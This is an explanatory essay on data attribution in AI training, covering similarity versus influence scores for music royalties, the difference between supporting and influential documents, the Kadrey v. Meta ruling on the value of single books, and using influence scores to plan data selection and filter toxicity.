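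Similarity search returns a list of songs even if the generator never trained on any of them. Running the same search on songs that were not in the training data helps show how much a match means. If the closest match there is just as close, the resemblance may only reflect how much songs in that genre have in common. The search can also miss songs that influenced the output. For example, a generator may learn how drums sound from thousands of recordings, none of which resembles the output more than many others do.

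Similarity is better evidence when the output reproduces a long, distinctive passage, since such a match is unlikely to happen by chance. Even then, the generator could have learned the passage from another copy, as with P and Q.

For some purposes, resemblance is what matters. Barnett and colleagues worry that users may copy an artist's work without realizing it. A musician about to release a song needs to know whether it sounds like an existing one, whatever the cause, so the search should include songs outside the training data.

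If a platform paid for training data based on its similarity to an output, a tribute band could earn as much as the group it imitates, even if the generator had learned nearly everything from that group's recordings. *Computational Copyright* (2023) therefore proposes paying for the training content that causally influenced an output, but acknowledges that measuring that influence directly would require an infeasible amount of retraining.

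Switching from similarity to influence scores does not guarantee a better answer. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes evidence that the same training tracks can rank at the top for different outputs, so a score may reflect the scoring method more than the generated song. A platform can check for this by comparing the top-ranked tracks for several unrelated songs. Instead of searching the training data, some systems record which music they took as input for each generation. This record doesn't show how much a recording influenced the output, because a system can take a recording as input and make little use of it.

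### Influential documents and supporting documents

Suppose a chatbot says Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the user asks for a source. The user wants a document that states the fact. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls finding such documents corroborative attribution. It distinguishes this from contributive attribution, which concerns how training data shaped the model's behavior.

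The training examples that influence an answer can differ from the documents that support it. Texts about other Polish scientists could make a model more likely to answer "Warsaw" when asked where Curie was born, even if they never mention her birthplace. Matlin and colleagues, summarizing earlier work by Chang and colleagues, note that influential examples can support an answer through such general associations without stating the fact. Anyone who cited these examples to the user would be giving sources that don't back up the claim.

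Conversely, a perfect citation can have no measurable influence. In the all-or-nothing version of the three-document example, P states the fact, but its leave-one-out effect is zero because Q states it too.

Researchers have often tested attribution methods by checking whether they find the passages that state a fact. Yu and colleagues note that BM25, a keyword search method, beat influence functions in tests by Akyürek and colleagues in 2022 and later by Chang and colleagues, but influence functions did better in a 2026 test by Jiao and colleagues. They attribute the conflict to the tests differing in several ways at once. BM25 doesn't use the model at all, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had never trained on any of the documents. Its wins therefore show that the tests reward finding relevant text, which is not necessarily the text that changed the model.

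In the retraining experiment by Yu and colleagues, removing the listed statements of the facts did much less damage than removing examples chosen by an influence function. A researcher who treated those statements as the correct answers would have given the influence function a lower score for selecting many of the examples that mattered more.

In the test on invented facts, using the new gradient and the average over top-scoring tokens together raised the share of documents stating the fact that several methods found, with gains of 35 to 72 percentage points. But only the new gradient helped much in the retraining experiment. A change that helps a method find statements of a fact may therefore do little to improve its predictions about retraining, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different models and data.

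Not every disagreement comes from confusing the two questions. In one of the tests with invented facts, the usual loss ranked a document that taught the fact 582nd out of 1,000, while the new gradient ranked it first. The fact appeared only in the documents written to teach it, so the low rank was probably a failure to detect influence.

The simplest way to find a citation is to search for passages that state the claim and read them. The best source may be one the model never trained on.

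### One book and a whole library

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries, which offer free copies of copyrighted works, and training its Llama language models on them. According to an article quoted in jmason.ie's *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025), an expert witness for Meta said a single book had an effect of less than 0.06% on standard benchmarks, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Meta argued that the authors' books individually had no economic value as training data, so there could be no market for licensing them.

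The measurement may well be a correct estimate of what one book adds to a model trained on millions of others. But a developer that wanted books would probably license many at once, and the effect of one book is a poor guide to what a large collection is worth.

Part of the problem is that a change can be too small to distinguish from noise and still not be zero. Suppose each book improved a benchmark score by a hundred-thousandth of a percent. That is thousands of times too small for the expert's test to detect, but if the effects simply added up, seven million books would improve the score by 70%.

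Usually the effects don't simply add up, because each new book adds less than the one before, and this makes the single-book figure even more misleading. Suppose that $n$ books are worth

$$v(n)=\ln(1+n)$$

A million books are then worth 13.8, but removing one of them lowers the value by only 0.000001. A million such effects add up to 1, about 7% of the collection's value. Dividing the 13.8 equally would give each book about 14 times its leave-one-out effect.

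Meta had considered the value of a whole collection before the lawsuit. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) recounts that in October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, a large shadow library, to find out whether its contents were worth training on, and planned to arrange licenses if they were. One employee called books the best resource they could think of, and Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licensing. Books are especially useful for training because they are long, consistent and generally well written, which helps a model handle long texts.

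Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) makes a stronger argument about the cost of making deals. It contends that authors, not publishers, usually hold the rights to license books for training, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, if not millions. The single-book effect matters here because a developer that already has the other books has little reason to pay an author more than that author's book adds, and the negotiation alone could cost more. This explains why individual deals might fail, but not why a collective license would.

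The plaintiffs argued in a footnote to *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that the argument about low marginal value leaves out collective licenses. They said publishers could obtain their authors' consent and negotiate for many of them at once. They cited internal documents in which Meta estimated OpenAI's spending on licensed data at more than $230 million a year and planned to license 10% to 20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta replied that the same documents described publishers without the necessary rights, less data than expected and unreasonably high fees.

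The authors also pointed out that Meta had built models without LibGen, and said that pirated books made its models only marginally better relative to some competitors. That comparison is closer to the right one because it removes a whole collection. It suggests that a developer can manage without those books, but it doesn't show that they are worthless.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on June 25, 2025, but not because a single book adds little. He held that it didn't matter whether a licensing market existed, because the authors had no legal right to fees from a use this transformative (one with a new purpose or character). Counting the missing fees as harm would be circular, since any copying could in theory have required a license, and every fair use case would then involve harm.

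Chhabria addressed the low value of each book later in the ruling, when he rejected Meta's suggestion that requiring permission would stop the development of language models. He reasoned that even if no single book justified a negotiation, developers would presumably want to license many books together, and he found it hard to believe that publishers would not start acquiring the necessary rights.

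The judge thought the authors had neglected a better argument, that models trained on copyrighted books would flood the market with competing books. The judge specified that this argument should be tested against a world in which language models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books. This differs from Gans's proposal, which compares a creator's profits with those in a world without the AI product. It also differs from removing only one author's books, since a model trained on everyone else's could still write competing novels.

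The authors presented no meaningful evidence for this comparison. Meta's expert reported that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of their books soon afterward. This compared sales before and after one product's release, and Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not ruled out future harm. But with no meaningful evidence on the other side, Meta won. The ruling binds only these thirteen authors and does not establish that training on copyrighted books is generally lawful. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, the authors' separate claims that Meta had distributed pirated books were still in litigation in April 2026.

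### Data that helped before and data that will help next

Matlin and colleagues argue against a general rule of planning further training by adding more examples like those that most influenced the current model. Such examples may add little once the model has learned what they teach, and data that has contributed little so far may become useful after the model has learned the prerequisites.

In the smooth version of the three-document example, P and Q together raised the probability that the model states the fact from zero to 99.8%. A third copy would add only about 0.2 percentage points, so the documents with the largest past effect are among the least useful to add now. A calculus textbook might instead have little effect on a model that can't yet do algebra and a large effect once it can.

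Matlin and colleagues write the value of a change to the data as

$$\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$$

Here $f$ is the ability the developer wants to improve, $a$ is the proposed change, $\theta_t$ is the model at this point in training, $w$ is the current data mixture and $B_t$ is the amount of training left. The effect of removing a document from past training doesn't account for most of these quantities. For example, it doesn't depend on $B_t$, although a developer with little training left may need different data from one with a lot left.

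The paper reports no new experiments, but it cites several results in which familiar signs of good data didn't predict how useful the data would be. For language models with 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing web text for its similarity to a trusted collection worked no better than choosing at random. In other studies where data was limited, models trained on filtered text eventually did worse than models trained on unfiltered text, because they had to train on the same documents repeatedly. These results show that the value of data depends on how it is used, but they don't directly test whether past influence predicts future value. Researchers who have used influence to choose data during training have had mixed results.

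According to Matlin and colleagues, attribution can add an explanation. A ranking of documents applies to the training run that produced it. But if a developer can work out what the top documents have in common, such as a certain structure, they can test that property on new text and perhaps build a filter that needs no further attribution. The table lists the evidence needed for different claims in this process.

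| Question | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behavior and counterfactual | Whether the same data would help in later training |
| What might explain it? | Inspection of the text, including rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions tested on separate data | Whether changing the training data would have the expected effect |
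| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work elsewhere |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how data, internal features and behavior are connected | Which data to use next |

A developer doesn't have to answer these in order. Changing the data can help even if the explanation behind the change is wrong.

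The approach may still not be worth the computing power. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing attribution-based filters with filters that need less computation, such as those based on how well a model already predicts a text. The comparison would use new text and give every method the same total computation, including any used to discover the property. They say their position fails if attribution-based filters don't do better under those conditions.

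### When the wrong measure is good enough

A measure that answers a different question can still be useful if someone tests the result against the real goal. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and colleagues (2025) wanted a language model to write less toxic text and used influence functions to rank the training documents of a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

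The scores had not distinguished harmful content from common function words and odd tokens in harmless passages. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and looked for clusters of high-scoring tokens instead of whole documents. They trained new models with a penalty on the selected tokens, about 2% of the total. Toxicity on new prompts fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, and fluency stayed within the normal range.

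The influence scores did not measure the effect of this penalty. They came from a small model, and the researchers used the selected tokens to train models with up to a billion parameters. This mismatch mattered less once they had trained the larger models and measured toxicity directly. All the models trained on the same collection of text, so the test does not show whether the method would work on other text.

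Xiao and Aranguri's probe for OLMo 2 also measured only resemblance, and its ranking would have been just a plausible guess if they had not retrained the model.

People can tolerate more mismatch when such a test is easy to run. A reader can check whether a cited document supports a claim, regardless of how the document was found. An engineer can check a repair on the retrained model. Royalties are much harder to check, because the test would require retraining without each catalog. A platform that pays by similarity and never runs such a test could underpay the same musicians for years without anyone noticing.
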